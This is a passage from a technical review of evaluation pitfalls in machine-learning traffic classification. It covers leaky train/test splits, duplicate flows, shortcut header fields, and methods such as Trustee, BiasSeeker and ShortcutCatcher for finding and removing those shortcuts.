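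The fall from 0.967 to 0.791 also suggests that holding out servers removed some names from training. If so, the server split may have held out whole services, as the recording split did with Roblox. FlowCon-X's drop from 0.781 to 0.588 could then be due to unfamiliar services as well as unfamiliar servers.

FlowCon-X never received server addresses or recording numbers, so it could use that information only if packet sizes and timing revealed it. Researchers can test whether those features reveal the recording by training a classifier, called a probe, to predict the recording from them. Sharma, Saini and Behl trained a probe on FlowCon-X's internal representation of each flow, and its accuracy was 29 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common recording. A probe trained on the raw flow features was 28 points above the same baseline. Adding a training penalty meant to remove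 this information made almost no difference, even at 13 times its normal strength. However, a probe can't show whether the trained model relies on the information.

### Flows that repeat exactly

Grouping by recording or server can still leave identical samples on both sides of the split, because different computers often exchange the same sequence of packets. *Universal Embedding Function for Traffic Classification via QUIC Domain Recognition Pretraining* (Luxemburk, Hynek et al., 2025) reports that a very simple method did surprisingly well on several datasets. *When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk et al., 2025) examines why, using 12 datasets and 15 tasks.

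The method describes a flow by the sizes, directions and timing of up to its first 30 packets. To classify a new flow, it adds up the absolute differences from each training flow and copies the label of the closest one. Identical packet sequences have a distance of zero. Jerabek and colleagues adjusted the weights of size, direction and timing for each dataset, and also tried taking a vote among all sufficiently close flows.

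On average, this baseline scored only 2.9 points below the best published result for each task, and it beat that result on two tasks. It identified the application for 74.2 percent of flows in ISCX-VPN. The best published model limited to packet sequences reached 63.9 percent, and the best model that also used payloads reached 79.9 percent.

In more than half of the datasets, over 50 percent of the samples were redundant. Many programs send the same requests, and automatic updates and scripts repeat them exactly. A random split can put copies of the same sequence in both the training and test sets, and the baseline can then classify a test sample just by finding its copy in the training set.

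The baseline scored higher on datasets with more duplicates within a class (Spearman correlation 0.74). Jerabek and colleagues are certain that this is because copies appear in both the training and test sets. The correlation alone does not establish that, since datasets with many duplicates may also have classes that are easier to separate. Scoring test flows that have an exact copy in the training set separately from those that don't would test the explanation directly.

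Some identical sequences have different labels, so no classifier that sees only the sequence can get them all right. Jerabek and colleagues calculate the maximum achievable accuracy as

(*N*_unique + *N*_same + Σ *m*ᵢ) / *N*

*N* is the number of test flows, *N*_unique is the number that occur once, and *N*_same is the number of duplicates whose copies all have the same label. For each remaining set of identical flows, *m*ᵢ is the number with the most common label. Suppose 100 flows include 40 unique ones, 50 duplicates with consistent labels, and ten identical flows, of which seven belong to application A and three to B. The maximum accuracy is (40 + 50 + 7)/100, or 97 percent.

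The limit was 93.5 percent for UTMobileNet21, a dataset of mobile applications, and between 98 and 100 percent for most of the others. The limit applies only to classifiers with the same input. For example, it was 98.8 percent on CIC-DoHBrw, which contains encrypted lookups of website names, but a published model that used other flow statistics reached 99.8 percent.

Conflicting labels are especially troublesome in attack detection. In CIC-IDS-2017, 52.4 percent of the malicious flows had the same packet sequence as a harmless one. A detector that flagged every such sequence would falsely flag at least 9.1 percent of harmless flows. Jerabek and colleagues suspect some of the labels are wrong.

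Some researchers argue that traffic studies should not shuffle examples and split them at random, as is standard in computer vision and language processing. They say network protocols make traffic much more repetitive than photographs or sentences, so a random split tests a model partly on what it has already seen. Random splits also fail in medical imaging when several X-rays show the same patient, so the fields probably differ only in degree. The problem is worse in traffic because samples from unrelated users can be identical.

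The baseline scored lower under other splits. On CIC-DoHBrw, its accuracy fell from 98.7 to 79.6 percent when the training and test data came from different DNS-over-HTTPS servers, although the maximum achievable accuracy hardly changed. On CESNET-QUIC22, its accuracy was 79.4 percent under a random split. When Jerabek and colleagues trained it on the first week instead, its accuracy was 75.5, 71.9 and 71.0 percent in the next three weeks.

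Deleting all duplicates would not necessarily make a test more realistic. If a phone sends the same update request every day, that request will recur in deployment, and a classifier can legitimately recognise it. Jerabek and colleagues accept duplicates on both sides of the split when they would also occur in real use.

### Choosing what to keep together

As with patients and hospitals, the right split depends on what researchers want to claim about the classifier. The table lists common claims and the test each one requires.

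| Claim | What to separate | What may appear on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| It will work next month on the same network | Dates, with training data first | Computers and servers |
| It will work for new users | Computers, and any recordings made on them | Servers |
| It recognises services on servers it has not seen | Servers | Computers |
| It recognises an application in a new recording | Recordings | Applications, which need several recordings each |
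| It will work on another network | Networks | Applications and services |

A split that is too strict can also give misleading results. On the Czech network, a simple address lookup recognised 58 of the 102 services with a recall above 99 percent throughout the three test weeks, while three services changed all their addresses. A test with only new servers would therefore be a poor guide to next week's accuracy on that network.

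Some claims require more than one kind of separation, which uses up data quickly. Suppose researchers hold out 20 percent of computers and 20 percent of servers, and flows are spread evenly across all computer-server pairs. Then 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the flows connect a held-out computer to a held-out server. The researchers can train on another 64 percent, but they must discard the remaining 32 percent, which connect a held-out machine to one used for training.

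The dataset also limits which splits are possible. If it has only one recording of an application, no split can test whether a classifier recognises that application in a new recording. Researchers need several recordings of each application, preferably from different computers and dates.

Yu and colleagues recommend that papers state whether a sample is a packet or a flow, what the split keeps together, and how many computers, address pairs or flows appear on both sides of the split. A split's name often leaves these details unclear. For example, "session-disjoint" in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* means separate recordings in the 5G data but separate days in the QUIC data.

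Luxemburk, Hynek and colleagues report 94.8 percent accuracy on website names absent from their encoder's training data. But to identify those names, the encoder compares each test flow with a million labelled flows from the same names and the same week, which the researchers separated from the test flows at random. The result shows that the encoder is useful for new names when labelled examples are available, although repeated flows may have made the comparison easier.

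The most direct test of a classifier meant for another network is to run it on data from that network. Sharma, Saini and Behl trained FlowCon-X on each of their two datasets and tested it on the other, using the three categories the datasets share. Its macro-F1 was 0.246 on the 5G data and 0.286 on the QUIC data. With five labelled flows per category from the new network, and without retraining the encoder, the scores rose to 0.676 and 0.416. These figures are uncertain because the experiment was run only once. An operator can run the same test before deployment by labelling a small sample of its own traffic.

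## Finding and removing shortcuts in traffic datasets

A lower score on new recordings or new servers suggests that a classifier relied on a shortcut, but it does not show which field was responsible. Fitting a decision tree to one identifier at a time can help, but only if researchers already suspect the right one. Several groups have therefore developed more systematic ways to find and remove fields that act as shortcuts.

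### Artefacts in intrusion-detection data

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, audited seven datasets used to test network attack detectors, covering more than 65 types of attack. Much of the traffic in these datasets comes from scripts running on small test networks, because real recordings raise privacy problems and are hard to label. The researchers found wrong labels, millions of nearly identical flows, and features that separate attacks from harmless traffic for reasons unrelated to the attack.

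In the CIC IDS 2017 dataset, every denial-of-service attack, which tries to overwhelm a server with requests, targeted the same web page. As a result, the total size of the server's replies was within about 1 percent of 11,595 bytes in 97 percent of cases, and no harmless flow had such a total. A detector can score well by learning the size of that page, but this would not help it recognise an attack on a different page.

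Flood and colleagues used this dataset to compare two detectors. LUCID, a neural network, received ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets. A random forest received only the total size of those packets, their total TCP size and the flow's duration. Both were 99.7 percent accurate, and the random forest made no errors once the researchers removed failed connection attempts. LUCID's extra detail may be useful on real networks, but tests on this dataset can't establish whether it is.

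In another dataset, UNSW-NB15, the transport protocol and the time to live (TTL) were enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98 percent accuracy. This artefact also distorts research on evading detectors. One evasion method, AJSMA, uses a neural network's gradients to alter the features of attack traffic until the network classifies it as harmless. Decision trees also classified the altered traffic as harmless in 16.6 percent of cases. Flood and colleagues made every model they tested misclassify attacks every time by changing the protocol to UDP and copying the TTL of harmless traffic.

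Finding such artefacts by hand takes time and a good knowledge of networks. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets and found that researchers rarely examined the raw traffic.

### Copying a model into a decision tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, start from the trained model instead of the data. Their program, Trustee, trains a decision tree to give the same answers as the model. A decision tree reaches each label through a series of questions about feature values, so a network expert can read its rules. Trustee needs only the model's answers and its training data, and it builds the tree in six steps:

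1. Run the model on its training data and replace the true labels with the model's answers.
2. Draw a random sample, train a tree on part of it, and test the tree on the rest.
3. Find the test examples on which the tree and the model disagree, and add extra copies of them, with the model's answers, to the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times and keep the tree that best matches the model.
5. Cut this tree down to the *k* branches that classify the most examples.
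6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 to produce several small trees, and choose the one that agrees most often with the others.

The extra copies in step 3 make later trees give more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong. Pruning is necessary because a full tree can have thousands of nodes, and its rarest branches often reflect overfitting. The last step makes the chosen rules less likely to depend on one random sample.

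Jacobs and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean how closely the tree's labels match the model's. They measure it with the F1 score, treating the model's labels as correct. Suppose a model labels 100 flows as malware. If the tree gives that label to 90 of them and to ten other flows, its precision, recall and F1 score for malware are all 0.9, even if none of the flows are malware.

The tree can have high fidelity even if it and the model use different fields. If the address and the timestamp both identify the application throughout the data, a tree that uses timestamps can perfectly reproduce the predictions of a model that uses addresses. Changing only the timestamps in some test flows would show whether the model's predictions depend on them.

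A tree that classifies most of the data with a handful of features is a warning sign of a shortcut, but the task may just be easy. An expert has to decide which is the case, and can investigate by removing the most important feature, retraining the model and extracting a new tree. A tree with low overall fidelity can still be useful if one branch accounts for most examples of a class. Jacobs and colleagues stress that finding no shortcut this way does not make a model trustworthy.

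In *ShortcutCatcher*, Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026) credit them with noticing that TCP timestamps can act as a shortcut. A computer's timestamps usually rise steadily from the time it last started. If researchers record one application after another on the same computer, each application gets its own range of timestamps. A decision tree can express this shortcut as a few cut-off values, which an expert would immediately recognise as unrelated to the applications.

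### Checking explanations with network experts

*Beyond Measurement Metrics* gives experts a larger role. It proposes that analysts look for suspicious patterns in heatmaps of packet bytes, for single packets and for whole applications, and then test each suspicion with other explanation methods, datasets or models. For example, if a classifier recognises Spotify by its destination port, an expert may judge the port to be an artefact, and the developers can hide it and retrain the classifier.

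Heatmaps for a convolutional network trained on ISCX-VPN showed that only the first bytes of the encrypted payload consistently affected its predictions. This fits the earlier evidence that ciphertext is little use, although heatmaps can't show why the first bytes matter.

Someone who knows networks can spot likely labeling errors in a chart of the dataset's ports. Ports 443 and 5355 were among the most common destinations. Port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic, but computers use port 5355 to look up each other's names on a local network. Many flows labeled as an application's traffic therefore probably did not come from that application.

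The paper is less clear about which fields the network depended on. The drop in accuracy described earlier came in two steps, of about 6 and 38 points, as the researchers hid ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers in the test data. The table and its caption conflict on whether the first step hid the ports or the other two fields, so hiding either could have caused the larger drop. The paper also does not measure whether analysts who follow its process find more shortcuts than those who don't.

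### Ranking fields before training

BiasSeeker, the method in *Bias in the Shadows*, looks for suspicious fields without using a classifier. It extracts all the packet fields that a standard analysis program can read, discards constant and trivial ones, and ranks the rest by their adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the label:

AMI(*X*, *Y*) = (*I*(*X*; *Y*) − E[*I*]) / (max(*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)) − E[*I*])

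Here *X* is the field, *Y* is the label, *I*(*X*; *Y*) is their mutual information, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. E[*I*] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels. An AMI of 1 means the field and the label determine each other, while an AMI near 0 means they are no more related than chance would produce.

In the earlier two-feature example, the AMI in a large dataset is about 0.71 for the shortcut and 0.28 for the core feature. AMI measures only how well a field predicts the label in the collected data, so a person must judge whether the field will keep predicting it.

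AMI subtracts the chance value because a field with many different values can seem informative by accident. If every packet had its own value, the field would identify every label in the dataset, but it would do so equally well after shuffling, so its AMI would be zero. Sequence numbers are close to this case. A classifier can link packets with similar sequence numbers, but AMI treats similar numbers as unrelated unless they are first grouped into ranges. BiasSeeker groups the values of some numerical fields, so its ranking depends partly on how it groups them.

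A shortcut that shares only a little information with the label can rank low on the list, although the researchers argue that any shortcut must share some and should therefore appear near the top. Two fields can also reveal the label only in combination, as in the exclusive-or problem, where neither input is informative by itself.

After the ranking, a person sorts the leading fields into three categories:

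| Category | Typical fields | How the researchers examine them |
|---|---|---|
| Data-leakage identifiers | IP addresses, ports, server name | Use knowledge of how the data were collected and labelled |
| Relative artefacts | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers, TCP timestamps | Compare AMI before and after replacing absolute values with relative ones |
| Task-agnostic fields | TCP window size, checksums, TTL | Compare their distributions on different networks |

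Replacing absolute values with relative ones lowered AMI most in the malware datasets, especially for timestamps, and least in the VPN datasets. A large drop suggests that the absolute values mainly identified a computer or a session.

For the third category, the researchers measured how much a field's distribution changes between two networks. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions *P* and *Q* is

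KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The researchers calculated it within each application and averaged the results, so a different mix of applications would not affect it. One network was stable and ran at 100 megabits per second. The other ran at 10 megabits per second, delayed packets by about 200 milliseconds and lost between 2.5 and 5 percent of them. The divergence was 2.36 for TCP window size, 0.53 for TCP flags, 0.06 for TCP length and 0.05 for IP length.

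The window size therefore depends heavily on network conditions, while packet lengths hardly changed. This makes window size a poor core feature for a model meant for several networks. The divergence alone does not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose, because window sizes could change on the slower network and still differ between applications. Training on one network and testing on the other, with and without the window size, would measure the loss.

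### What hiding the suspected fields changed

The researchers also hid suspected fields and measured the effect on NetMamba and a decision tree. The table shows NetMamba's accuracy, in percent, with different fields set to zero. CrossNet2021 contains application traffic, SurfsharkVPN contains mobile application traffic sent through a VPN, and Ransomware contains ten malware families.

| Dataset | All fields | No addresses or ports | No server name | No TCP timestamps | No sequence or acknowledgement numbers |
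|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| ISCX-VPN | 88.5 | 83.1 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2 | 94.1 | 97.8 | 95.9 | 85.7 |
| USTC-TFC | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Ransomware | 39.1 | 28.7 | 37.9 | 40.8 | 41.4 |

Hiding addresses and ports lowered accuracy on every dataset, by 1.4 to 10.3 points. The researchers write that hiding the server name also consistently lowered accuracy, but NetMamba's accuracy rose slightly on three of the six datasets. Some of these small changes are probably due to chance. For example, the public version of CSTNET-TLS1.3 lacks the message that contains the server name. If the researchers used that version, hiding the name changed nothing in the input, and the 0.3-point drop is variation between runs.

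Hiding sequence and acknowledgement numbers had the largest effect on SurfsharkVPN, where NetMamba lost 10.5 points and the decision tree lost only 1.4. A field's AMI is the same for both models, so it can't be used to predict which model will depend on that field.

None of these tests shows whether hiding a field would help in deployment. The researchers split the flows of each category 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data, apparently at random, so a shortcut that worked in training would also have worked in the test. In the two-feature example, removing the shortcut lowers test accuracy, even though it would help in a deployment where the shortcut reverses. Removing the core feature does not change test accuracy, because the classifier was already relying on the shortcut. A developer who judged fields by such a test would therefore keep the shortcut rather than the core feature.

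### Testing each removal on a second dataset

ShortcutCatcher avoids this problem by judging each field on a second labelled dataset, called the verification set. It has the same features as the training data but comes from a later time or another network. The program repeats four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the training data, using the features that remain.
2. Rank the features by their importance to that classifier.
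3. Remove each of the top *k* features in turn, retrain without it, and measure accuracy on the verification set.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose absence gave the highest accuracy in step 3.

The loop ends when no features remain, and the program returns the version that did best on the verification set. Zhao and colleagues then score it on a third dataset, the check set, which the program never uses to choose features.

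The total time is at most about *d*(*T*ₑ + *kT*), where *d* is the number of features, *T*ₑ is the time for one ranking, and *T* is the time to train and test one classifier. On one dataset, a random forest with *k* = 5 took 86 rounds, about 500 training runs and 2.5 hours. Trying every subset of 86 features would require about 8 × 10²⁵ training runs.

The program needs to consider several candidates in each round because the top feature may be worth keeping. With *k* = 1, it must remove the top feature every time, and it found no improvement on this dataset.

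Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the VPN traffic in ISCX-VPN, which covers six types of service, and on traffic from the 120 websites in CSTNET-TLS1.3. They also used two collections of Android traffic. App-Time contains 27 applications recorded in two periods a month apart, and App-Ver contains different versions of 25 applications. The features were packet header fields, with each IP address split into four numbers. The classifiers received single packets for the website task and the first five packets of each flow for the other tasks.

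In the simpler scenario, the verification and check sets contained later traffic from the same collection. In the harder one, the researchers also simulated a move to another network by replacing each address in the later traffic with a substitute, adding a random offset to each flow's TCP timestamps, and recalculating the checksums. The table gives the random forest's macro-F1 in percent.

| Dataset | Change | Test set from the training period | Check set, all features | Check set, after removal |
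|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Time | 88.0 | 11.0 | 43.7 |
| VPN | Time and place | 53.9 | 11.4 | 36.4 |
| App-Time | Time | 75.6 | 55.8 | 59.3 |
| App-Time | Time and place | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| App-Ver | Time | 77.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| App-Ver | Time and place | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites | Time | 72.6 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| 120 websites | Time and place | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

The scores in the third column differ between scenarios because the researchers chose the test set at random in the "time" rows and by date in the "time and place" rows. On VPN traffic, this change alone lowered the test score from 88.0 to 53.9 percent, which suggests that the classifier had relied on features tied to the time of recording.

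On later VPN traffic, the original classifier scored 11.0 percent, below the about 17 percent expected from random guessing among six equally common services, so the shortcuts had become misleading. Removing them raised the score by nearly 33 points, to four times its original value. The check set had only 240 flows, so the final score is uncertain by several points, but chance can't account for a gain this large. Some of the remaining loss may have another cause, such as later flows of a service coming from applications unfamiliar to the classifier.

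On the 120 websites, removing features never helped when only the time changed, because the addresses still identified the websites. After the simulated move, removing features more than doubled the score. The program can therefore treat the same field as useful in one deployment and as a shortcut in another, depending on the verification set.

Results for other models were less consistent. On VPN traffic after the simulated move, a small neural network scored 21.2 percent before the removals and 21.1 percent after. A larger pre-trained network, TabICL, improved from 4.9 to 26.5 percent.

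The final scores are better read as estimates for these models and features than as the true difficulty of classifying encrypted traffic, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret them. On App-Time after the simulated move, TabICL reached 30.3 percent and the random forest reached 26.5 percent, and neither model received packet timing.

### Checksums that identified flows

On App-Time, ShortcutCatcher first removed two parts of the destination address and then the TCP checksums of several packets. The receiving computer uses these checksums to detect damaged data. Their importance was unexpected because they depend on each packet's contents and so normally vary from packet to packet.

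Many computers leave the checksum calculation to the network card, a practice called checksum offloading. Software that records traffic on the same computer copies outgoing packets before the card has inserted the correct value. Zhao and colleagues found that all the packets of a flow therefore had the same checksum in the recordings, so the checksum acted as a flow identifier.

The researchers had kept each flow on one side of the split, so a value unique to one flow would not have helped the classifier recognise flows in the test set. They explain that the dataset's creators recorded one application after another, so each application had its own range of identifiers. The IP addresses may also have contributed, because computers include both in the checksum calculation, so flows to the same server could have had related checksums.

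BiasSeeker's comparison of networks might not have revealed this problem. Its developers found that checksums varied less between environments than some other fields, and distrusted checksums mainly because they have no meaningful connection to the application. The fault in App-Time came from the recording computer, so comparing two networks could miss it if researchers used the same recording setup on both.

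After the removals, the random forest still used the IP length of each flow's fourth packet. This is a more plausible core feature, because the amount of data in an early packet can depend on how an application communicates.

### What a simulated move can't reveal

The simulated move makes part of ShortcutCatcher's success circular, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They suspected that addresses and timestamps were shortcuts, altered those fields in the verification set, and then found that removing them helped. The checksum discovery also depended on this alteration, because changing the addresses meant recalculating the checksums. Without the recalculation, the later recordings would have had the same fault and the checksums could have remained useful.

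The results on unaltered later traffic do not have this weakness, and they include the largest gain on VPN traffic. But on the other datasets, removing features gained at most 4.2 points when only the time changed, even in a further test that also split the training-period data by date. A verification set recorded independently on another network would be a stronger test, but such datasets are scarce. The results also don't include a comparison with deleting all addresses, ports, timestamps and checksums, so they don't show how much the automatic search adds to what an expert would do anyway.

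The verification set can be small. On App-Ver after the simulated move, 25 labelled flows, one per application, raised the average score from 16.6 to 27.1 percent. The result had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across different choices of flows. With so few examples, the program can easily keep a set of features that happens to suit them. The check set guards against overstating the gain, but it shares the verification set's simulated changes, so it can't show whether the features would work on a third network.

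Removing one feature at a time can also miss combinations of features that act as shortcuts, because the remaining features can make up for the missing one, as in Yu and colleagues' tests on flow identifiers. The loop removes a feature in every round even when the score does not rise, so it may eventually remove the whole combination, but it may discard a useful feature first. Zhao and colleagues suggest removing groups of features together.

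### Trying to train the recording out of a model

Removing header fields does not help when packet sizes and timing themselves reveal the recording. The training penalty with which Sharma, Saini and Behl tried to remove this information from FlowCon-X, in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, was a form of adversarial training. A second small network tries to predict the recording from FlowCon-X's internal representation. In simplified form, training adjusts the main network to minimise

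*L*_service − λ*L*_recording

*L*_service is the loss for identifying the service, and *L*_recording is the second network's loss. The main network therefore lowers its own loss by making the recording harder to predict, and λ sets the weight of *L*_recording.

After training, the researchers froze the main network and trained a probe to predict the recording from its representation. The table gives the results on the 5G data for different values of λ. The last column shows how many percentage points more accurate the probe was than always guessing the most common recording.

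| λ | Macro-F1 on services | Recording probe above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.584 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.576 | 31.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.607 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 30.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.569 | 31.9 |
| 2.0 | 0.562 | 29.0 |
| Raw flow features | – | 27.9 |

Raising λ 200-fold hardly changed the probe's accuracy or the service score. Sharma, Saini and Behl also claim that the representation revealed more about the recording than the raw features did. The differences do not support this claim, because the raw-feature result has a standard deviation of 8.5 points. A representation can't contain more information about the recording than the network's full input, although it can make that information easier for a simple probe to use.

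The probe on raw features is an important control because it checks whether the unwanted information was detectable before training. In the Czech QUIC traffic, where that information was the week of recording, this probe could not identify the week, so the adversarial training had nothing to remove. Probes on the trained representation also did no better than guessing for any value of λ, but their failure is not evidence that the training removed anything.

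In the 5G data, removing all information about the recording would also have prevented the network from identifying services. Every recording has a single service label, so any representation that reveals the service also narrows down the recording. If the 75 recordings were of equal size and spread evenly over the six services, knowing the service would raise the chance of guessing the recording from 1 in 75 to about 1 in 12. That would account for about 7 of the roughly 30 points in the table, though the real recordings differ in size. It would be fairer to have the second network distinguish only between recordings of the same service, because the main network could remove those differences and still identify the service.
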